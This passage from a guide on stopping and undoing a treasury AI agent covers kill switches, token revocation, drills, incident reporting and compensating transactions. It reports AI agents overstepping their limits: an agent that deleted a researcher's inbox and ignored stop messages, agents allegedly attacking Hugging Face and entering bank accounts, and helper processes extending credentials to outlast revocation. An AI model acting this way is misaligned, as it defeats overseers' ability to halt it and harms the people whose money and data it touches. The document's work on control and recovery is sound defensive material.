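3. Preserve the evidence. Restarting a copy usually erases its working memory, so technicians should disconnect and freeze each copy, then save its memory, its logs and the emails it read.
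4. List the affected actions. The list starts from the last time the records agreed, here 10:45, and includes scheduled payments, ledger edits and anything the agent's helpers did.
5. Notify. The banks already know from step 2. Next come the suppliers whose payments went astray, the software supplier, the insurer and, if it looks like theft, the police.
6. Repair. The company recovers what it can, corrects the ledger and removes the cause.
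7. Restart, with lower limits at first.

These steps overlap, but disconnecting the agent has to come before saving its memory. If saving took ten minutes and the agent could still pay out £10,000 a minute, it could pay out £100,000 before the save finished.

If the cause turns out to be a model update from the previous Tuesday, the list of affected actions covers five working days and has 2,500 entries, which would take 83 hours to review at two minutes each. Staff can use traces to pick out the tasks that touched a particular supplier or account.

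When the agent restarts after a two-day stop, 200 invoices worth £400,000 are waiting, and 12.5 new ones arrive every hour. The £50,000 hourly cap allows 25 average-sized payments an hour, so the agent must run at its cap for 16 working hours to clear the backlog. The treasurer may want to raise the cap, but this is when she has least reason to trust the agent. She should test it first on old invoices. If the fault affected 1% of actions, 300 test invoices would give a 95% chance of seeing it again, but a fault affecting 0.1% would need about 3,000 for the same chance.

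### Why one stop button is not enough

Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, points out that AI systems increasingly run across several cloud services and countries, so there is often no single physical off-switch. The treasury agent has the same problem on a small scale. Each way of stopping it leaves something running:

| Step | What it stops | What continues |
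|---|---|---|
| Shut down the four copies | New decisions by those copies | Helpers on other servers, and anyone with a stolen credential |
| Close the gateway | New payments through the gateway | Payments that the banks have already accepted |
| Revoke the credentials | New sign-ins | Tokens that have not yet expired |
| Freeze outgoing payments at Bank B | Everything still waiting at Bank B | Payments from Bank A and trades at the broker |

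Queued payments are easy to forget. If the agent scheduled 25 payments of average size on Monday for Wednesday morning, Bank B will send £50,000 on Wednesday even if the agent is still switched off.

Stopping an agent can also leave a currency hedge incomplete. Suppose the company owes a German manufacturer €230,000, about £200,000, due in March. To protect the company against a rise in the euro, the treasurer tells the agent to hedge by agreeing today's price for ten purchases of £20,000 each. If the agent is stopped after four purchases, £120,000 of the bill remains exposed, and a 5% rise in the euro would cost the company £6,000. The agent has done nothing wrong, and nobody at the broker knows that six more trades were planned.

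American banks are reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it created, according to a Reuters report summarised in The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

Revocation delay is the time between withdrawing a credential and every system refusing it. A signed token includes its own expiry time, so Bank B's payments system can accept it without checking whether it has been revoked. When the treasurer revokes the agent's access, the bank's token service stops issuing new tokens, but the old ones work until they expire.

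The most that can leave in that time is the rate of payment multiplied by the token's remaining life. At five payments of £2,000 a minute, or £10,000 a minute, and before any cap:

| Token life | Largest loss after revocation | Average loss, if the stop comes at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| 5 minutes | £50,000 | £25,000 |

A cap of £50,000 an hour would also limit the loss from a 60-minute token to about £50,000, but only for payments that the cap counts. The three payments on Tuesday did not go through the gateway, so its cap did not count them. The company would need Bank B to apply its own cap.

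Reconciling more often eventually reduces losses more than shortening tokens further. If reconciliation runs every 15 minutes, up to £150,000 can leave before anyone notices, and a five-minute token allows another £50,000 to leave, for a total of £200,000. Cutting the token's life to one minute would reduce the possible loss by £40,000, while reconciling every five minutes would reduce it by £100,000.

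Bank B could instead check every payment with its token service, which would make revocation almost immediate. But a fault in that service would then stop all the company's payments.

A helper can lengthen the delay by exchanging its token for a new one before the old one expires. If its token expires at 11:05 and it exchanges it at 11:04 for one that lasts five minutes, it can make payments until 11:09, and it could start another helper at 11:08. The token service should therefore never give a helper's token a later expiry than its parent's.

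### Stopping at once, finishing the task or falling back

A unit of work is a group of steps that leaves the records consistent once every step is complete. For the German invoice, the steps are buying the euros, paying the supplier and marking the invoice as paid. The company can interrupt the agent in the middle of a unit, let it finish the unit, or hand the work to a simpler system.

| Way of stopping | When it fits | Main weakness |
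|---|---|---|
| At once | Suspected theft, manipulation or repeated wrong payments | Leaves tasks half done |
| After the current unit | A planned update, or a fault that does not affect the work in hand | The current unit may be the harmful one |
| Fall back to a script | A stop that lasts hours or days | The script may rely on ledger entries that the agent got wrong |
| Fall back to a person | Urgent or unusual payments | Too slow for all the work |

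With each payment capped at €10,000, the four copies can send at most €40,000 (about £35,000) if each finishes one payment. They also need a deadline of perhaps two minutes, because a copy stuck in a loop will never finish.

A clerk who handles 50 actions a day can do only a tenth of the agent's work, so the company should decide beforehand which tasks come first, probably payroll, taxes and invoices due that day. A script can pay the routine invoices, as long as it has its own credential and checks each invoice against an order that an employee entered.

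Breeden raised the same question about whole institutions in her June speech, asking whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukraine arranged for its banks in 2022. On a smaller scale, the treasury company could pay urgent bills from Bank A if Bank B were unavailable.

### When an abrupt stop does more harm

Stopping the agent at 16:00 on a Friday could leave employees in Germany without Monday's wages. If the treasurer suspects only that the agent is paying invoices too early, she can stop new invoice payments immediately and let the payroll go out after a clerk has checked it.

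Stopping an agent that screens a bank's payments for fraud may unavoidably cause harm, because the bank must then either let payments through unscreened or hold them all. The News International reports that banks are testing backups for functions including fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. An attempted fix can also spread the fault, as happened at Knight Capital when staff removed the wrong code.

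Stopping an agent may be sensible for one company but harmful if many companies do it at once. If a software vendor found a fault and switched off its treasury agent at 200 companies that each pay suppliers £200,000 a day, £40 million in payments would be delayed each day, and some suppliers would need that money to pay their own bills. Unless the fault is severe, the vendor would do better to lower every agent's limits and stop the agents in groups.

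### Who may order a stop

The treasurer, the finance director and whoever is on duty should each be able to stop the agent alone. Restarting it should require two people. An unnecessary stop usually costs less than a missed fault. For example, if an hour's interruption costs £5,000 and a faulty agent would send £100,000 during a ten-minute investigation, stopping first is cheaper whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 5%. If a working cap limits that amount to £50,000, the threshold rises to 10%.

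Staff may not know whom to call. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, and the FCA found that these firms had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions, according to National Law Review.

People must be able to stop an agent without relying on it to comply. A message telling it to stop is text for the language model to interpret, and a copy that has hung won't read it. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) mentions an agent that deleted the entire inbox of a safety researcher at Meta. She wrote at the time that her messages telling it to stop had no effect and that she had to run to the computer it was using. The treasury agent should be able to halt itself when something looks wrong, but it must not be able to restart itself, edit the list of people who can stop it, or change their phone numbers.

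Someone outside the company should also be able to stop the agent, in case the company's own systems fail. Bank B can freeze the account, but it should call back on a known number before acting on a phone request, because a fraudster could otherwise block the payroll. This check can be lighter than the one for a payment, since a mistaken freeze is easy to lift.

If a customer has given an agent her password, her bank has less precise ways to stop it, because blocking the login also locks her out. David Sacks, a technology investor quoted in The Blaze, argues that banks should support agents through authorised connections that the customer can limit and revoke. He gives the link between American Express and Meta's agent Muse as an example.

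### The kill function in the EU's trading rules

EU trading firms have had to build a stop of this kind for years. Under RTS 6, officially *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, the firm would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

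The kill function doesn't reverse completed trades, so a firm may still hold a large position after using it. The function may also have cancelled the orders that would have reduced that position. RTS 6 separately requires a firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to have other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions.

RTS 6 also requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and the firm must periodically test its emergency contacts, including those for nights and weekends.

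A second way to stop orders is for the exchange to cancel them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it can't delete them itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The treasury company's closest equivalent would be a clause in its contract with Bank B that lets either side cancel everything in the queue.

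### Market-wide halts for faulty AI

These measures don't help much if thousands of agents at different firms go wrong at the same time. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank of England's simulations to explore, and the Bank has not proposed a rule. Computer Weekly reports that Members of Parliament had already criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

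Stock market halts have had mixed results. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. China introduced a similar mechanism on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The mechanism closed the market that day and again on 7 January, and the regulator then suspended it. Investors who feared being locked in may have made a halt more likely by rushing to sell as the limit approached.

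Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, whatever the cause, but a halt aimed at faulty AI would require officials to establish that AI was responsible. They could not be expected to do that within seconds. American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading helped shares to plunge and recover within minutes. A halt would also trap firms with half-finished hedges, and trading might move to other countries where agents were still active.

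Denton, a Bank of England staff member writing in a personal capacity, suggests a narrower tool. If agents depend on card networks, banks and payment messaging, withdrawing their access could act as a kill switch, and authorities could restore it later. He proposes preparing such powers in advance for high-risk situations and leaves open whether a central bank, a consumer regulator or a new authority should hold them.

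An agent might use cryptocurrency instead of bank payments. Denton answers that, at least for now, agents would still need exchanges to convert it into ordinary money. A harder objection is that whoever holds the switch could stop a company from paying its staff and suppliers, by mistake or under political pressure. Stopping one faulty product seems better than stopping a market, provided banks record which product sent each payment.

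### Discovery and notice in 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 suggest that a firm running an agent may be slow to learn what the agent has done. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to its August report, OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents were the likely attackers.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents took some 17,600 actions in two and a half days, and that the clean-up took up the time of Hugging Face's whole security team for two weeks. If so, the clean-up lasted more than five times as long as the attack.

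In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the delay was much longer. The access occurred in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September. At least 72 days passed between the access and the notice, including at least ten after OpenAI knew. The treasury company should look for trouble in its own records and its banks' records, because the AI developer may not be the first to know.

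The evidence about banks is weaker. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her state had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". The Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, confirms the investigation but not the infiltration. Mayes did not identify the banks or the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges. According to Infobae, nobody has reported what the agents did or whether any customers were harmed.

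Axios reported in October that American banks had found traces of agents in customers' accounts. Sacks, who favours wider use of such agents, thinks most of these customers had shared their logins so that an agent could act for them, which may break a bank's terms but isn't an attack. However, a follow-up by CBS News found that some agents appeared to have entered without permission. A bank that sees only a valid login can't easily tell whether the customer authorised the agent.

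### Reporting duties and deadlines

Financial firms have to report serious incidents to their regulators, whether or not AI is involved. The main rules in late 2026 are these:

| Rule | What a firm must report | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Major incidents involving information technology | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | An update within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest update |
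| US: banking regulators' notification rule | Computer-security incidents that materially disrupt a bank, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines that such an incident has occurred | None under this rule |
| UK: payment firms | Major operational or security incidents | 4 hours after detection | Updates and a final report |
| UK: regulated firms generally | Matters with a serious regulatory impact | Immediately | As the regulator requires |

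The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. Suppose a bank detects a fault in its own payments agent at 9:00 on Monday and decides at 14:00 that it is serious enough to report. A British payment firm would have had to report by 13:00, an hour before that decision. The DORA deadline would be 18:00 on Monday, and the American one 2:00 on Wednesday. All three clocks start only after the firm detects the fault, even if the harm began earlier, so a firm that fails to notice a fault from June to August misses no reporting deadline in those months.

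British regulators are due to move firms to a common system of initial, intermediate and final reports in March 2027. In their December 2024 consultation, they defined an operational incident as a single event or a series of linked events, a definition that fits an agent making the same small mistake 100 times. DORA also lets repeated incidents with the same apparent cause count together as one major incident.

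The EU's separate AI Act may fit linked agents less well. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance on reporting serious incidents assumes that each incident involves one AI system and one occurrence. If the treasury agent and a supplier's agent misread each other's messages and pay the same bill back and forth, it may seem that neither system caused the problem. That case would probably fall outside the Act's reporting duty anyway, because that duty covers high-risk uses such as credit scoring.

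The treasury company's duties come mainly from its contracts and payments law. British law gives a customer up to 13 months to tell its bank about an unauthorised payment, but the customer must do so without undue delay once it knows. A larger business may have agreed to a shorter limit. If the incident exposed employees' bank details, the company may also have to inform the data protection regulator within 72 hours.

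### Reporting near-misses

In a speech in October 2026, the FCA announced that its existing rules for reporting major incidents will also cover significant AI failures, as well as near-misses. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. According to The Paypers' account of the speech, firms' reporting "must" extend to such cases, which sounds more like an expectation than a settled change. Firms should prepare for the duty but not assume they know the reporting threshold until the rule is published.

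Near-misses are valuable because they are more common than incidents. If a company's controls stop 95% of its agent's failures, it has 19 near-misses for every incident. At that rate, a company with one incident a year has a near-miss about every three weeks, and could have learned about the weakness from any of them.

However, if 200 companies each reported three refused payments a day, the regulator would receive 600 daily reports, mostly about controls that worked. It would be better for companies to report only failures that got past at least one control or were harmless only by luck. They would report, for example, a forged account number that got past the agent and its monitor before Bank B rejected it.

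Firms may also fail to report incidents if they expect punishment. American aviation has reduced this problem since 1976 by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have made less progress. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such events and promised to favour disclosure even when an event's significance is uncertain.

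### Drills

A drill should measure how long the stop takes in each system, because the slowest system determines the loss. The company can give a test agent the same connections as the real one, a very low cap, and instructions to send £1 every 30 seconds between the company's own accounts. Staff then order a stop and record the last payment or trade that each system accepts. The results might look like this:

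| What to measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to decision | 6 minutes | £60,000 gone at £10,000 a minute |
| Decision to last accepted action | Bank A 1 minute, Bank B 5, broker 22 | The agent stopped after 22 minutes, although the average was about 9 |
| Planted actions that staff found | 17 of 20 | They missed two scheduled payments and a helper |
| Urgent payments made through the fallback | 9 of 12 by 18:00 | Three employees or suppliers waited |
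| Time to reach Bank B at 21:00 | 40 minutes | The emergency number was out of date |

Companies are most likely to leave the planted actions out of a drill. Without them, nobody can tell whether the list of affected actions is complete. A drill should also include a false alarm, to test whether staff stop the agent promptly and restart it properly. Another test should be an order to stop from someone who lacks the authority to give one.

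RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their continuity arrangements, including the shutdown, once a year. That is not often enough to show that a stop is reliable. A stop that fails one time in five would pass four drills in a row 41% of the time, and the chance falls below 5% only at 14 passes in a row. The company can test the automatic parts every week and run the full exercise, with phone calls and clerks, once a quarter.

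At least one drill should assume that other firms are in trouble too. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, asked financial firms in August to prepare for simultaneous disruption across several firms or shared technology. Suppose a faulty update affects 200 companies that use the same agent, and all of them phone Bank B at once. If the bank has ten people answering and each call takes six minutes, the last company waits 114 minutes. At £10,000 a minute with no cap, it would lose £1.14 million while it waited. The treasurer should therefore check during the drill that she can freeze the account herself on the bank's website.

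## Reversal: which financial actions can be undone

Freezing the account at Bank B stops more money from leaving but doesn't recover what the agent has already sent. The treasurer could mean any of five things when she says she will "reverse" a payment, and each requires different people to cooperate. Suppose the agent has paid the German supplier's €2,300 invoice twice.

If the second payment is still waiting in Bank B's queue, she can cancel it. The supplier never receives the money, and only the ledger needs correcting.

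A database rollback returns stored data to an earlier state. A company can roll back its own ledger, but undoing the ledger entry for a payment does not return the money.

A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one without erasing it. If the supplier sends another invoice next month, the company can pay €2,300 less, and both original payments stay on the bank statement.

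In a recall, the company asks for the money back, usually through its bank. The company gets it back only if the supplier agrees to return it.

The last possibility is that someone else repays the company. Its bank, its insurer or the agent's software vendor might cover the £2,000, in which case the German supplier keeps the money and whoever reimbursed the company bears the loss. The treasurer should record each claim alongside the payment it relates to. Otherwise, the insurer may cover a duplicate payment that the German supplier has also refunded.

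### Why payments become final

After finality, the sender can no longer revoke a payment or trade, but the recipient can still choose to return the money.

Payment systems are designed to make payments final because recipients use the money. Suppose the supplier spends the £2,000 on a haulier, and the haulier spends it on fuel. If the company could reverse its payment a week later, somebody would have to take the money back from the supplier, the haulier and the fuel seller, or one of them would be left short. A supplier who feared this would delay shipping.

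Databases have the same problem. As Korth explains in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, restoring the old data is not enough if another transaction has already read the new data. The database has to abort that transaction too, which may force it to abort others, and the chain can grow out of control. A database therefore never aborts a transaction that has committed (made its changes permanent). To repair a committed mistake, it needs a compensating transaction.

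Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent's principal can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A company can fully undo a wrong entry in its ledger if it has a record of the earlier balance, can restore that balance alone, and no one outside the company has received money because of the error. A settled payment meets only the first of these conditions. The bank statement shows the old balance, but the company can't restore it alone, and the supplier has received the money.

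### What can be reversed, and what stays changed

The table applies these distinctions to actions a financial agent might take. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.

| Action | Possible reversal | Whose cooperation it needs | When it is too late | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment still in the queue | Cancellation | The bank's | When the bank sends it | Almost nothing |
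| Card payment | Refund, or a dispute through the card issuer | The merchant's, or that of the firms that decide the dispute | When the deadline for disputes passes | The buyer may have used the goods |
| Settled bank transfer | Return of the money | The recipient's, unless the scheme's rules provide another route | Often when the recipient withdraws the money | Both payments stay on the statements |
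| Stablecoin transfer | A new transfer back | That of whoever controls the receiving wallet | When the recipient moves the coins on | Both transfers stay on the public ledger |
| Executed trade | An opposite trade at the current price | Any willing buyer or seller's | Never, but the cost changes with the price | The gain or loss, and two sets of charges |
| Credit application | Withdrawal | The lender's, to delete its records | When the company has accepted and spent the loan | The lender may keep a record of the application |
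| Closed account | Reopening, or a new account | The bank's | When the bank refuses to reopen it | The account number may be new, and payments may have bounced |
| Disclosed data | None | – | When somebody reads it | The reader still knows it |

The American ACH network, the SEPA schemes for euro payments, instant payment systems and large-value systems each have their own rules on who may request the return of a bank transfer, for what reason and by when. The company's contract with its bank may add earlier deadlines. The treasurer should write down the exact terms and the phone number to call for every route the agent can use, so that a clerk who needs to recall a payment doesn't first have to find out whether the deadline has passed.

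The last row is the easiest to misjudge. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the company can delete its copy of the message and even persuade the competitor to delete theirs, but this doesn't undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class even when the sender can delete the stored message.

### Undoing a task step by step

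The treasury agent's tasks have several steps, so it may have to compensate for several actions at once. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long database transaction, which would hold up shorter ones, into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga, so that other work could run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions repair the effects of the completed steps.

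If T₁, T₂ and T₃ succeed and T₄ fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁,

where C₃ compensates for T₃, and so on. The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

Suppose a German supplier sends an invoice for €9,200, or £8,000 at €1.15 to the pound, and the broker bills the company £10 for each trade. The agent's task has five steps:

1. Record a debt of €9,200 in the ledger.
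2. Move £8,000 from Bank A to Bank B.
3. Convert the £8,000 into €9,200.
4. Pay the supplier.
5. Mark the invoice as paid.

At step four, Bank B rejects the payment because the account is not on the approved list. A clerk phones the supplier and learns that it has cancelled the order. By then, £1 is worth €1.17.

| Compensating step | Result |
|---|---|
| C₃: sell €9,200 at €1.17 | The company receives £7,863.25, which is £136.75 less than it spent |
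| C₂: move the money back to Bank A | Bank A receives £7,863.25, not £8,000 |
| C₁: add a credit of €9,200 to the ledger | The company owes nothing, and both entries remain |

Including the two trades, the failed task cost the company £156.75. If the pound had fallen to €1.13 instead, the company would have made £141.59 before charges. Either way, the company ends up with a different amount of money than it started with.

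The undo software has to take the amount for C₂ from the result of C₃. If it copied £8,000 from its record of step two instead, it would also send Bank A £136.75 of the company's other money. If Bank B held no other money, the transfer would fail and leave the saga partly undone.

Running every compensating step can also be the wrong response. If the supplier had only changed banks, the company would still owe it €9,200, so C₁ would delete a genuine debt. Selling the euros would be wasteful, since the company would have to buy them again a few days later. The company should instead keep the euros, confirm the new account by phone and finish the task. How many steps to reverse therefore depends on why the task failed, and the software may not have that information.

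### Undo systems for agents

A programmer can write the compensating steps for a fixed task in advance. An agent chooses its own steps, so something has to work out the compensating steps while the agent runs, or at least match each action with its opposite.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to have people judge an agent's results after it acts, because results are often easier to judge than the code that produces them. This is acceptable only if the person can then undo a bad result. GoEX can either restore a saved earlier version of a file or database, or call an opposite action, such as deleting a message the agent has just posted.

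If GoEx has no opposite action stored, it prompts the language model to propose one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new type of action. That is reasonable for chat messages, but the treasury agent can send up to €10,000 in a single payment. Developers can instead supply the opposite actions themselves and restrict the agent to actions that have an opposite.

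For actions that cannot be reversed, GoEx limits what the agent can reach. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user might tolerate an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to deal with her bank. They describe the design of GoEx but do not report measurements of how often its undo succeeds.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to groups of agents that plan a task together. It relies on a language model to plan the task and to find the compensating steps. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved more of the work into ordinary software. RAC works like this:

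1. It logs every tool call, with its inputs and result.
2. If a call fails, it retries when the fault seems temporary, and otherwise looks for another tool that can do the job.
3. If both fail, it rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates for each completed action, latest first.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

In simulated airline customer service, an ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of tasks, compared with 97% for both RAC and SagaLLM. Handing a difficult case to a person also counted as success, as long as the agent left nothing half done.

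A harder test resembles the treasury agent's failed task. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent then had to cancel the first two. Ordinary agents failed all three attempts, SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC succeeded twice. When Perera and colleagues switched to a more capable model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. Still, the results give no reason to expect a better model alone to solve the problem.

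Undo software can also reverse too many actions. In one test without limits on time or cost, SagaLLM kept changing its plan and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. These were simulated, but if each had been a currency trade with a £10 charge, the total would have been about £340,000. Compensating actions therefore need operating limits too. Their budget should be separate from the normal one, because a faulty agent may have already used that up, which would cause the gateway to block the repair.

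### Actions with no opposite

If RAC can't find an opposite action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no lasting effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification. Printing a line of text has no opposite, for example, and an error message each time would be a nuisance. The assumption would be dangerous for a treasury agent, because RAC could skip a payment that nobody can recall and then report that the rollback had finished.

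Waghmare and Sufi make the opposite assumption and put any tool they don't recognise in their most severe class. Their scale runs from R0 to R4. R1 requires exact restoration, and R2 allows a limited difference that the principal has agreed to accept, such as the £156.75 in the failed task. They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 (57%) in R4.

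Those ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, he matched the draft on 75 and chose a more severe class for 67. He left two tools from the payment company Stripe unrated for lack of evidence about how they work. One sets up a payment recipient and the other converts currency, and a treasury agent might routinely do either.

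*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes settling such questions before the agent acts. Each rule that allows an action would also name the compensating action, and an action without one would need explicit authorisation. For the treasury agent, the rule for currency trades could permit an opposite trade of the same size, while the rule for supplier payments would record that no reliable compensation exists. According to the paper, this is where production systems fall furthest short of its design.

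Few researchers have studied how to reverse agents' financial actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback. Those 27 include methods for correcting an agent's own memory, which is much easier than recovering money. Methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

The treasurer's screen should show these differences, because a single "undo" button would suggest that reversing the ledger entry also recovers the money paid to the supplier. TaskVM, the system in *Task-State Governance* (2026), previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks those it cannot compensate for.

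### When nobody knows whether the payment went out

The company has to know what happened before it undoes anything. If Bank B paid the supplier but its reply got lost, the agent may conclude that step four failed and try to sell euros the company no longer has.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents handle lost replies. It ran each of 12 tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a fault that let the action take effect but blocked the confirmation. Comparing the runs in each pair shows whether an agent failed because of the fault or because it couldn't do the task.

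Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. They recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. When the software simply retried, it repeated the action in 53.3% of trials. On a wire transfer, which the agents always completed without the fault, retrying sent the money twice in 35% of trials.

Idempotency keys, the labels that let a bank recognise a retry, removed all the duplicate wire transfers. Across all 12 tasks, however, they reduced duplicates only to 45.4%, because just three of the simulated services supported them. Sah and colleagues also tried a log on the agent's side, which hardly helped because it could show that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the other system had acted on it.

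The main results come from models far weaker than those a company would use in late 2026, although Sah and colleagues saw the same gap with newer commercial models. Whichever model the treasury company uses, its undo software should read Bank B's own record of the payment before compensating, and wait if the record isn't available yet.

### The danger of restoring a backup

Restoring a backup returns records to a known state, but unlike compensating for each action, it also erases any work other people have done since the backup. If the treasurer restores Monday's ledger on Wednesday, she removes the agent's wrong entries along with two days of correct entries by the clerks.

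Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files. After an agent had edited a file and another writer had added to it, restoring the original erased the other writer's work. Merging the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In their database tests, deleting a table the agent had created could also erase a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would report success.

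Restoring the agent itself creates a different problem. Suppose copy 3 crashes at 10:20, and technicians restore its memory from 10:00. Copy 3 has no record of the supplier it paid at 10:14, so it pays again. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a separate log of irreversible actions that the restore does not affect. When the restored agent tries to act, a language model compares the request with the log:

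- If the request has the same meaning as an earlier one, the software returns the old result without acting again.
- If it differs in something important, such as the recipient, the software blocks it and shows the earlier entry.
- If it reuses a credential that works only once, the software warns the agent first.

The comparison helps because a restored agent may word the same request differently. For payments, though, the gateway can catch the repeat by checking its list of idempotency keys, without a language model.

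### Recovering 20 duplicate payments

Suppose a fault causes the treasury agent to pay 20 suppliers twice, at £2,000 each, putting £40,000 at risk. The treasurer first tries to stop the payments that haven't left Bank B, because she has the least time to act on those. She then asks the banks to contact the other recipients.

| Outcome | Payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled in the queue | 8 | £16,000 |
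| Returned with the recipient's consent | 7 | £14,000 |
| Already withdrawn and not returned | 5 | £10,000 |

The company recovers £30,000 and is left £10,000 short. If it still buys from any of the five suppliers who kept the money, it can deduct £2,000 from their next invoices, as long as they accept this. It may have to sue the others, which could cost more than the £2,000 each one owes.

Of the 12 payments that left the bank, five were lost. At that rate, each additional payment cancelled in the queue would save the company £833 on average, which is the argument for keeping payments there longer. If all 20 had been in the queue, the company would have lost only some of the treasurer's time.

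### Designs that create time

The simplest such design is delayed release, in which the agent prepares a payment and the gateway waits a day before sending it to the bank. In the meantime, other software can look for duplicates, compare the invoice with the order and check whether the agent has since behaved strangely. Without these checks, the wrong payments still go out, just a day later. A 24-hour delay that starts at 18:00 on Friday ends before anyone returns to work, so the company should measure the delay in working hours.

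A hold delays only selected payments, such as the first one to a new account. It affects fewer suppliers than delaying every payment, but it misses any wrong payment that looks ordinary, as duplicates usually do.

Staged commitment holds back a task's outside effects until every step is ready. *Cordon* (2026) collects these effects, checks them together with the agent's authority and the sources it relied on, and releases them only if everything passes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) immediately carries out actions it can compensate for, but queues transfers and emails and tells the agent it has done so. If the task fails, it deletes the queued actions, so nobody has to recall them.

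Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other damage, while most alternatives completed 0–7%. A method that restored earlier checkpoints and replayed the steps completed 53%, so Atomix did not clearly beat it on this measure. In a separate email test, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones.

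This protection depends on correct labels. If a programmer wrongly marks bank transfers as reversible, Atomix sends them immediately. The agent also can't hold back the currency conversion until after the payment, because it needs the euros to pay. Once the task is ready, Atomix releases the held actions one at a time, so if a task pays one supplier from Bank A and another from Bank B, the first payment may go through and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software outside the two banks can't make both payments succeed or fail together.

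Escrow goes further: a third party holds the money and pays the supplier only when an agreed condition is met. For a £100,000 machine, the company could require an engineer's signed confirmation that the machine works. Escrow would add little protection if the agent could write that confirmation. Arranging a neutral third party for a hundred £2,000 invoices a day would also take far more work than the added protection would justify.

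### The price of waiting

Delaying payment of an invoice that isn't due yet does almost no harm. Delay causes problems when a payment is urgent or when a supplier waits for the money before shipping.

The treasury agent makes 2,000 payments a month, over 20 working days. If 0.1% are wrong, that is two payments a month, worth £4,000 in total. If staff notice 60% of wrong payments within a day, a one-day delay would let them cancel £2,400 of payments a month on average. The delay would save £1,000 a month if five in 12 of those payments would otherwise have been lost. But if 1% of all payments are urgent and delaying each one costs £50 in late fees or lost discounts, the delay would also cost £1,000 a month.

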